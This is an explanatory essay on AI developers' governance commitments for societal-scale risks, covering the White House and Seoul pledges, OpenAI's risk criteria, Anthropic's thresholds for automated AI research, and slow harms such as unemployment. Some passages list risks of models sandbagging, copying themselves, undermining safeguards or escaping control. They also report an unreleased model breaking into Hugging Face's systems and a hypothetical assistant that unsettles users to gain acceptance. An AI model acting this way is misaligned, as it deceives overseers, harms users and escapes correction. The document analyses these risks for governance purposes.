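# Internal governance commitments by AI developers for societal-scale risks

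## What developers have promised and what makes a risk societal in scale

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Since 2023, these companies have made public promises about the large harms their models might cause. They have promised to test models before release, protect them from theft, publish what they learn about the dangers and, under stated conditions, hold a model back. The promises concern how a company governs itself: which dangers its staff look for, how much it spends looking for them, who may question a decision and who may stop one.

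Nearly all of these promises were voluntary at first. California and New York have since written some of the same steps into law. At the White House in September 2026, the heads of several AI companies signed another voluntary accord, which President Trump called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

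### What counts as societal in scale

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, released a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but no leader of Meta did. The statement does not define societal-scale risk beyond these two comparisons, and its signatories did not promise any specific action.

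About two weeks later, two computer scientists at Berkeley, Critch and Russell (2023), offered a definition in *TASRA*. They separated harms to individual persons from harms to an entire society, and called the second kind societal-scale. They added that harms to individuals and groups also qualify once they are sufficiently widespread. They set no figure for "sufficiently", so the boundary is a matter of judgment. By this definition, the same email assistant causes individual harm if it makes one user anxious and societal-scale harm if it makes a large part of the population anxious.

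Critch and Russell classify societal-scale risks by accountability, whereas most earlier work described a single AI system with the wrong goals. They use a fault tree, a diagram from safety engineering whose branches together cover every way a failure can come about. The answers to up to five yes-or-no questions place each harm in one of six classes.

| Class | Answers that lead to it | Illustration |
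|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group is primarily accountable for the technology | Trading algorithms from many firms interact and knock over $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes |
| Bigger than expected | One group is accountable and expected no major effect on society | An advice chatbot spreads to over half of people in their twenties, and groups of friends quit their jobs together |
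| Worse than expected | The group expected a major effect but no substantial risk | An email assistant learns that users accept more of its drafts when it makes them nervous |
| Willful indifference | The group expected a substantial risk and intended no harm | A company keeps a profitable system that creates problems for its users, over objections from staff |
| Criminal weaponization | The creators intend harm and do not act for a state | Terrorism |
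| State weaponization | The creators intend harm and act for a state | War or civil war |

The first illustration is the real "flash crash" of 2010. The next three are fictional stories.

Critch and Russell acknowledge that a scheme can cover every case without being useful. Theirs is useful here because it helps show which risks one company's promises can reduce. A developer can help address unexpected harms by promising to study a product's effects before and after launch, and indifference by promising to hear staff objections. Diffuse responsibility is much harder for one company to address. In one of their stories, automated companies trade more and more with each other because it is faster and cheaper, until people can no longer shut the system down. Each company does what its competitors do, and none has to break a promise. Critch and Russell conclude that preventing this requires institutions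 that can monitor the combined behaviour of many firms.

The scheme is a poor fit for the main concern of many company policies, which is that a stranger will use the company's model to build a biological weapon. The tree's questions are about the creators' intent, and here the creators intend no harm. Read literally, the tree classifies misuse that the developer foresaw as willful indifference, which seems harsh if the developer took serious precautions.

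### Commitments, goals, recommendations and legal duties

Company documents on these risks contain several kinds of statement that look alike. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, contains good examples. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risks" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

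A commitment is a public statement of what a developer will do, specific enough that someone could tell if the developer broke it. For example, Anthropic has committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If seven months passed without a report, anyone could see that the company had broken this commitment.

A goal is something a company aims for but may miss. Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". One goal is to develop a method of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them (Anthropic, 2026). Missing that goal would be embarrassing, and Anthropic has promised to report it if it happens, but it would not breach a commitment.

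Anthropic makes recommendations for the whole AI industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, it recommends that developers whose models could help a well-resourced team create new biological weapons make a strong argument that those models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The requirement to "comply with" the framework matters most because it lets the state enforce a company's description of its own practice. Anthropic handles its duties under the law in separate documents.

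The verb is usually the best guide to whether a statement is a commitment. "We will publish" commits the company, while "we will strive to", "we aim to" and "we expect to" do not, or at least not to a result. But the distinction can be unclear even within a single policy. In its table of planned safeguards, Anthropic writes that it "will" complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security, and a footnote calls the entries in that column commitments drawn from elsewhere in the policy and from related documents. Yet in February 2026 Anthropic had listed launching such projects among its example goals, which it says are not hard commitments. If the projects were not completed, critics could cite the table as evidence of a broken commitment, and Anthropic could cite the earlier list as evidence that it had only set a goal.

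### From the White House to the company frameworks

The first joint promises came in July 2023, when seven companies agreed to eight commitments that the White House had coordinated. Tech Policy Press' *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count* lists the seven as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies undertook to:

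1. have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to tell whether audio or images come from AI;
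6. report publicly what their models can and cannot do;
7. prioritise research on societal risks;
8. build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The eight promises differ a good deal in how easily anyone could tell they had been broken. It is easy to check whether a company has a reward scheme for reported flaws, but hard to imagine what evidence would show that it had failed to help with society's greatest challenges. Tech Policy Press published a call for specific timelines and for auditing and monitoring, and researchers later scored companies on the promises using what the companies had made public.

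Several of the eight commitments use the word "societal". The first commits companies to red-teaming "in areas including misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns" and then lists priorities. In the copy OpenAI posted in *Moving AI governance forward*, the relevant entry reads, in full, "Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination". Biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves have separate entries. So within eight weeks the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a statement that used "societal-scale" for risks on the order of nuclear war, and their companies had agreed to a text that gave bias and discrimination as its examples of societal risks. Critch and Russell's definition covers both, provided the discrimination is widespread enough. But a company that tests thoroughly for bias has kept a promise about "societal risks" without examining any of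 the risks the May statement was about.

The scope was narrow too. Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than any released at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. That September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* for a second group of companies instead covered models stronger than the signatory's own best. Without that change, a company that trailed the leaders could have signed and never built a model the promises covered. In both versions, the companies intend to keep the promises only until binding rules on "substantially the same issues" come into force. In July the White House described the promises as only a first step towards binding obligations.

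In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen organisations from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia went further by each promising to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it assesses and handles severe risks, before the next summit, in France. The British and South Korean governments announced the agreement, which AGORA has archived as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the signatory would stay below them. The signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

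That is a much stronger promise than any of the eight from 2023. But its strength depends on where the thresholds lie, and each company sets its own, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. The Seoul text still includes research on societal risks, but as one item in a list of existing good practices, while the new thresholds and refusals apply to "severe risks".

Anthropic had already published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) dates the company's own to December 2023. Most frameworks require the developer to have stronger safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of ability, known as a capability threshold. METR found that the dangers they most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

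The deadline passed in February 2025. In March, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had yet to publish a framework, including Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu. Outsiders could establish this failure without access to the companies because the Seoul text specified what to publish and by when. By December 2025, four more organisations had joined the original sixteen, and METR counted twelve published frameworks.

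### Why a company would bind itself

Promises of this kind cost money and can delay a product, but they can also earn a company trust. In the 2023 text, the signatories accept that thorough red-teaming is essential both for "building successful products" and for public confidence in AI, so the promise looks much like ordinary commercial prudence.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks recruitment can help spread one firm's restraint to others, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice for which it was known. He asks these recruits to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and reports that "almost without fail" those companies then became much more interested in the practice. Microsoft similarly hoped, in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure,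 and trustworthy AI* (2023), that the White House commitments would "propel the whole ecosystem forward".

The evidence that rivals follow is only suggestive. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. But METR had been promoting the idea to the whole industry, governments were pressing for it by the time of the Seoul summit, and Anthropic would get the credit if its claim were accepted. Anthropic makes a stronger case that its policy changed its own behavior. It says it built better filters against chemical and biological misuse because the policy required them before launch. A rule adopted in advance gives safety staff a requirement to cite when a release date is close.

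Another reason for developers to make commitments is to influence legislation. Announcing the 2023 commitments, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Anna Makanju, said they would contribute "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new laws. A company whose existing practices become the legal standard has less to change than its competitors. This seems to have worked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Companies may also hope that a promise might persuade a government not to legislate, though they do not advertise this motive. The hope is plausible. When the White House presented the 2026 accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according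 to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

A common objection to these commitments is that the company making them also writes them, interprets them and can amend them. Anthropic's policy illustrates all three powers, partly because Anthropic describes them more openly than most developers do. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic "sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and decides what to redact". Under the policy, a designated executive makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". That executive and the chief executive decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, but the board and an outside trust must also approve if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. The two executives also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after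 consulting the trust. The policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023.

Developers can amend even their central promises. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that language in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe if less careful rivals carried on. It published the change and its reasons, as its own rules require. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to accept it, because they think a company does better to admit its limits than to retain a promise it would not honour. They also report that some people now trust Anthropic's commitments less. This hurts the company, because its promises can attract recruits or put pressure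 on rivals only while those groups believe them.

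## Deciding which harms a commitment covers

A company that promises to hold back dangerous models must first decide which dangers it means. It then tests for those harms, builds safeguards against them and considers them in launch reviews. It may also pay attention to other harms, but the commitment doesn't require it to stop anything because of them. Weapons and cyberattacks are easy to include. It is harder to decide whether to include three classes of harm that involve AI taking over human work or damage to institutions.

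The automation of AI research means using AI systems to design, train and test other AI systems. The fear is that if better models help to build still better ones, progress may be too fast for a company's safety staff, its rivals and its government to react. The automation of paid work extends the same process to the rest of the economy, where the harm is lost jobs, income and bargaining power. Wider social disruption is harm to institutions, public opinion or the balance of power from causes other than automated work, such as a flood of fake accounts before an election.

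The classes of harm overlap. For example, a company might automate its research and gain a lead that lets its home country dominate others. If a commitment names only the cause (automated research) or only the effect (a shift in the balance of power), people could dispute whether it covers the other.

### How large a harm, and in how many incidents

The published definitions set very different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main voluntary safety framework, covers "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

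California's Senate Bill 53 sets a far lower bar for "catastrophic risk", at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion of property damage. But the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

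OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It uses California's figures but mentions only deaths, while the statute also counts serious injuries. If "thousands" in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the voluntary threshold is at least 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for financial damage. A cyberattack that did $5 billion of damage would count under the legal document but fall well short of severe harm under the voluntary one. When OpenAI (2026) announced the legal document in May, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

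European law has no body count. The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the European market. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the risk must be able to spread at scale. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, names four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess:

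- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples of where to look include economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", without giving a figure, and declines to adopt any statutory definition in its voluntary policy. The company can therefore include a harm that nobody foresaw, but it can also decide that a harm is not quite catastrophic.

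For automation and social disruption, California's "single incident" condition matters more than its numerical thresholds. A rise in unemployment or a slow loss of trust in elections is not an incident, however large it becomes, so lowering the threshold from 50 deaths to five would not cover either.

### OpenAI's five criteria

The most explicit published test for choosing risks is OpenAI's. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria, which the company based partly on a framework from Meta:

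1. **Plausible.** There is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of a model's abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm could plausibly reach the size OpenAI has defined.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using existing tools without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline.
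5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible measure can put it right.

Three areas meet OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (OpenAI's term for automating AI research). OpenAI calls these Tracked Categories, and each has its own capability thresholds.

OpenAI also has a lower tier of five Research Categories, for abilities that do not meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. They cover a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperform on tests (sandbagging), survive and copy itself, undermine safeguards, and help with nuclear or radiological weapons. For these categories, OpenAI promises only to study how the harm might happen, work on ways of measuring it, and share summaries "where feasible".

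The treatment of nuclear weapons shows how much the criteria depend on what a company can test. Although few harms are more severe, OpenAI moved nuclear risks down to the research list in 2025. It explained that the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting.

The criteria may change. OpenAI told reporters in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, seemed to be reaching the highest cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, that it needed an approach that "extends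 beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

The 2025 version still appears to be in force. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new training practices. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with its November models, has the same three Tracked Categories. The plans OpenAI described in August concern monitoring, alignment and security during training, so the rewrite may well leave the list of harms unchanged.

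### Automation of AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all cover this class, for somewhat different reasons. OpenAI used to treat self-improvement as part of a broader category, model autonomy. It separated the two in 2025 because it saw a distinct danger in a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". If new abilities arrive faster than staff can test for them, the rest of the framework stops working, including the parts about weapons. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also sets thresholds for machine-learning research, on the grounds that a sharp acceleration in AI progress could be destabilising.

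Anthropic shares this worry and is also concerned about shifts in power. Its threshold applies to models that can do all the work of large, top-tier research teams, or dramatically accelerate it, in fields where a sudden advance could endanger international security or quickly upset the balance of power in the world. Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, it tests only for the automation of AI research, using a numerical definition, because models are probably strongest in that field and their progress there is easier to assess. The current tests might therefore not detect a model that met the threshold by transforming weapons research but was mediocre at AI research.

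With this threshold, Anthropic includes one kind of wider social disruption in its policy on catastrophic risk. It also recommends that developers whose models reach this level restrict what insiders can do with them, "up to and including the company's CEO". That is sensible if the worry is power, since the people who run an automated research team would be the first able to misuse it. But the threshold covers only shifts in power that come from faster research. It would not cover a government that used ordinary models to watch and silence its opponents, though that might also upset a balance of power.

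### Automation of paid work

None of the three companies' frameworks sets a threshold for job losses. OpenAI counts hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage as severe harm, but none of its tracked or research categories is about employment.

Anthropic acknowledges that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important" and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. The usage policy does little about unemployment because it restricts what customers may do with the company's models, and an employer who replaces its call-centre staff with Claude is an ordinary customer. The research can describe job losses but does not oblige anyone to limit them.

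*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts severe harms from AI into four areas: misuse by people, misalignment (a model knowingly acting against its developer's wishes), mistakes, and structural risks. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing the behaviour of any one of them would not have prevented the harm. The paper's technical plan addresses misuse and misalignment but not structural risks.

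Mass unemployment fits the description of a structural risk well. Thousands of employers each cut a few jobs, partly because their competitors are doing the same, and the AI works as its developer intended. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility in Critch and Russell's scheme.

### Wider social disruption and the removal of persuasion

Developers disagree most about this class, and OpenAI has changed its position on it. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks. A model would have reached the Critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The April 2025 version removed persuasion. OpenAI presented the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

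OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion does not fit the new criteria and that many of its problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". The company said it would handle persuasion by other means. It forbids the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations. It also sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a group that sets standards for labelling the origin of images and video, and has supported state laws on such labels in Florida and California. Some of these measures may do more against propaganda than a test before launch would, but no level of persuasive ability now obliges OpenAI to delay a model.

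In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denies that this "gets OpenAI off the hook". He also put the question to o3, one of OpenAI's own models, which recommended restoring persuasion as at least a research category. A chatbot's opinion is weak evidence, but there is a gap in OpenAI's reasoning here. Failing the five criteria explains why persuasion is not a Tracked Category, but not why it is missing from the Research Categories, which OpenAI created for capabilities that fail the criteria. To leave persuasion off both lists, OpenAI would have to think that persuasion could not even contribute to severe harm, which is hard to reconcile with the Critical level it had set 16 months earlier.

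OpenAI's commitments covered persuasion again in 2026 because the EU Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists it as one of four systemic risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples. The framework describes three tiers of increasing danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It also estimates the probability and severity of those three risks, but not yet of manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that watching how people use a released model may work better than testing it beforehand.

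By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, likely causing severe harm. So at least one competitor thinks developers can define a dangerous level of persuasive ability in advance, although measuring whether a model has reached that level is harder.

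### Three harms put through the tests

Three invented cases show what the definitions do in practice.

- **A biological attack.** A person with basic scientific training uses a model to produce a known pathogen and kills 3,000 people.
- **A rise in unemployment.** In a country with 170 million workers, employers replace staff with AI, and unemployment climbs from 4% to 9% over three years.
- **An influence campaign.** A foreign government uses a model to run tens of thousands of fake personas in the month before a close election, and its preferred candidate wins. Nobody dies.

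The table is slightly simplified, because OpenAI's criteria apply to capabilities rather than single events. It is also based on a literal reading of the wording, and a company's own reviewers might decide some of the doubtful cases differently.

| Test | Biological attack | Unemployment | Influence campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: plausible | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| OpenAI: measurable | Pass | Fail | Doubtful |
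| OpenAI: severe | Pass | Probably pass | Fail |
| OpenAI: net new | Pass | Depends on the description | Doubtful |
| OpenAI: instantaneous or irremediable | Pass | Fail | Doubtful |
| California's catastrophic risk | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The EU Code's four named risks | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Anthropic's thresholds | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Google DeepMind's thresholds | Pass | Fail | Pass if the harm is severe |

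The biological attack passes all of these tests, which is unsurprising because companies and legislators had such attacks in mind when they wrote them. OpenAI can measure the relevant ability in advance, using evaluations of how much a model helps at each of five stages in making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release.

Unemployment could be severe enough to meet OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions" of dollars in economic damage. A rise of five percentage points would put 8.5 million people out of work. If each lost $50,000 a year in wages, the total would be $425 billion a year. Employers' gains might offset some of this loss, but OpenAI does not say whether economic damage is net of gains to others.

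Whether the unemployment is net new depends on how one describes it. High unemployment in general is not new, since the American rate roughly doubled, to 10%, in the recession that began in 2007. But the lasting replacement of office workers by software would be net new, because the tools of 2021 could not have caused it.

Two criteria exclude unemployment more clearly. No pre-launch test of a model closely tracks how many people will lose their jobs, because that depends on prices, employment law and managers' decisions. The harm is also not instantaneous, and it can be remedied as long as governments can pay benefits, retrain people or stimulate demand. California's law excludes unemployment because it does not arise from a single incident and it damages incomes rather than property.

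The influence campaign does not meet the severity criterion. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and dollars, and the campaign produces none of these directly, though a stolen election may be a disaster for a country. Whether the campaign meets the other criteria is less clear. Governments ran influence campaigns long before 2021, but they were more expensive. Experiments can measure whether a model changes people's minds, but this is only loosely related to the outcome of an election. Rerunning the election is a possible remedy, but few countries have tried it. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 after evidence of an online influence campaign.

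A drafter who wants to cover influence campaigns would therefore have to change how the commitment defines harm, for example by counting serious damage to an election as severe in itself. To cover unemployment, the drafter would have to drop the requirements that there be a test before launch and that a harm be sudden or irreparable.

### Harms that build up slowly or combine

Critics argue that tests of this kind miss some of the worst outcomes because such tests depend on identifiable events. Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) make this case at length in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass them on.

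As AI replaces people in each role, these institutions have less reason to respond to them. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies can ignore its citizens more easily. The effects also reinforce each other, because those who gain economic power can use it to shape opinion and laws, and the new laws may speed up the replacement. People might eventually lose the ability to influence their future, permanently, even if no AI system rebels and no single decision looks catastrophic.

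This scenario clearly fails OpenAI's measurability criterion, because no test of a single model can closely track how far a whole society has come to depend on AI. The scenario is severe and net new, and Kulveit and colleagues offer a causal path, although its likelihood is open to doubt. The harm would be slow, but OpenAI's fifth criterion also admits irremediable harms, and permanent loss of control over the future would be one. OpenAI's criteria therefore exclude the scenario because of the limits of testing, and would do so even if OpenAI became convinced that the danger was real.

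Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, considers how several disruptions caused by AI might interact and do more damage together than each would alone. For example, unemployment might make people more likely to believe propaganda, and the resulting political turmoil might leave a government too weak to respond to a cyberattack. OpenAI's severity criterion is poorly suited to such cases because it requires a threat "within the capability area" that would be severe by itself. Three separate disruptions that each cost $80 billion would all fall below the threshold, even though they total $240 billion.

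Developers consider some interactions. OpenAI warns that a model that is skilled at hacking and can act for long periods without direction might disable the company's means of tracking every other risk. Engineers can study this interaction in a laboratory because it involves two abilities of one model, whereas the combinations that worry Bales involve labour markets and parliaments.

The usual reply is that a single company can neither measure nor prevent such harms, and that governments should deal with them. Shah and colleagues argue that structural risks are much harder for a developer to address, because they often require new norms or institutions. OpenAI makes a similar point in its remarks on persuasion, and Anthropic observes that risks to society "depend on the actions of many developers". The point about prevention is persuasive, because if one company refused to sell models that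 replace office workers, employers could buy them from another. Governments can tax, pay benefits and regulate every developer at once, which no company can do. There is also a case for keeping a framework narrow, because if nobody can test whether a threshold has been crossed, nobody can tell whether the developer has broken its commitment.

The point about measurement is weaker. A developer cannot measure unemployment across an economy, but it has records of the work customers give its models, which governments mostly lack. These records would not show whether anyone lost a job, but they could show which kinds of work are moving to AI and how fast. A company could promise to publish them on a fixed schedule. OpenAI already prefers monitoring after launch to testing before it for influence operations, and there seems to be no reason the same approach could not apply to work. Its Research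 Categories show that a company can also promise to study a harm it cannot yet measure.

Leaving slow harms to governments also works only if governments address them. California's law does not cover them. The EU Code directs signatories to consider economic security and the concentration of power, but unlike cyberattacks and manipulation, these are not among the risks every signatory must assess. The US federal government has said it prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Unemployment may therefore go unaddressed if a developer excludes it from its framework as a matter for government.

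## Measuring automation and telling it apart from other disruption

A company that promises to act once automation reaches a certain level needs a way to tell when it has. Anthropic has published a detailed test for the automation of AI research, but none of the main frameworks has one for jobs. Both are hard to measure because the effect of automation is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Benchmark scores and payroll records show only what happened, so what would have happened has to be estimated.

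### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic treats its threshold as crossed if either of two conditions holds. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning up to five times what those staff cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all of their work for $4 billion would count. It makes sense to include models that cost more than people, because the danger comes from what the models can do, and a company racing its competitors might pay extra for researchers it can copy.

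The other condition is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three parts:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the normal rate. "Normal" here means both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without such help.
2. Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
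3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose a developer's use of computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each triple in a normal year. Together these gains are worth 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, and because the gains multiply, the total gain for that year is 9 × 9 = 81 times. Reading "double" as 18 times would set the threshold much too low, since an 18-fold gain is only about 1.3 normal years of progress.

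Automated researchers can improve algorithms, but they cannot quickly build chip factories. If computing power still grew only threefold in the year, they would have to make algorithms 27 times as efficient to reach a combined gain of 81 times, which would mean three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

Doubling researchers' productivity is easier than doubling AI progress, as Anthropic points out, because doubling what goes into research does not necessarily double what comes out. A team that writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips to finish the same experiments. The best-known figures about AI at Anthropic concern code. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, and according to Fortune (2026), Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic added that the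 eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures quantity and not quality. The increase is good evidence that the work has changed, but it doesn't show that AI progress has doubled.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its highest threshold for self-improvement at either a superhuman AI research scientist or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Because OpenAI can look up how long a generation took in 2024, it doesn't have to estimate how long one would take today without AI. But a fivefold speed-up is a late warning, and OpenAI would still have to judge whether its models had caused it.

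### The July 2026 revision

Anthropic has had trouble defining its threshold for AI research. It introduced the threshold in October 2024 and split it in March 2025 into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatic acceleration. It reworded the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In the July revision, Anthropic decided that steady or slowing AI progress would not cross the threshold, even if the company estimated that progress would be far slower without AI tools.

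Suppose the easy improvements run out, so that human researchers alone would achieve a yearly gain of only 3 times instead of 9. AI tools make up the shortfall and keep the gain at 9. Since 9 is 3 × 3, AI has doubled the rate of progress, producing in one year what would otherwise take two. But models are improving no faster than they did the year before, so the threshold has not been crossed.

Anthropic made the revision because it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which better models speed up work on still better ones. If other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution, there is a good argument that the trend will continue. The revision is also more practical because Anthropic can measure the actual gain of 9, whereas the 3 is a guess.

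However, half of the company's progress in the example already depends on AI, and its staff may understand less of the research than they used to. If something temporary was slowing progress, such as a chip shortage, the pace would jump once that ended. Anthropic could still act in time if it predicted the jump, because the threshold covers a doubling that it expects as well as one it observes, but this would depend heavily on its forecasts.

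Even under the revision, Anthropic must still guess how fast it would have progressed without AI and decide what caused the difference from its actual pace. The cleanest way to measure AI's effect would be to take AI tools away from a randomly chosen half of the company's research teams. Few companies would accept the delay, and the experiment would understate the effect anyway, because the teams without AI would benefit from discoveries made by the teams with it.

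Surveying staff takes far fewer resources but is unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic relied partly on an employee survey to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It also criticised the argument for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

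METR had particular reason to distrust people's reports of their own speed. In a trial it ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but there is little reason to think people have become better at judging how much time a tool saves them.

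### How near the threshold Anthropic is

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). It concluded that it had not crossed the threshold but, according to SiliconANGLE, was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

Anthropic was even less sure in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, because the uncertainty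 in the estimate is far larger than 0.03. "Less than two" was perhaps accurate, but it misled readers about how close the estimate was to two.

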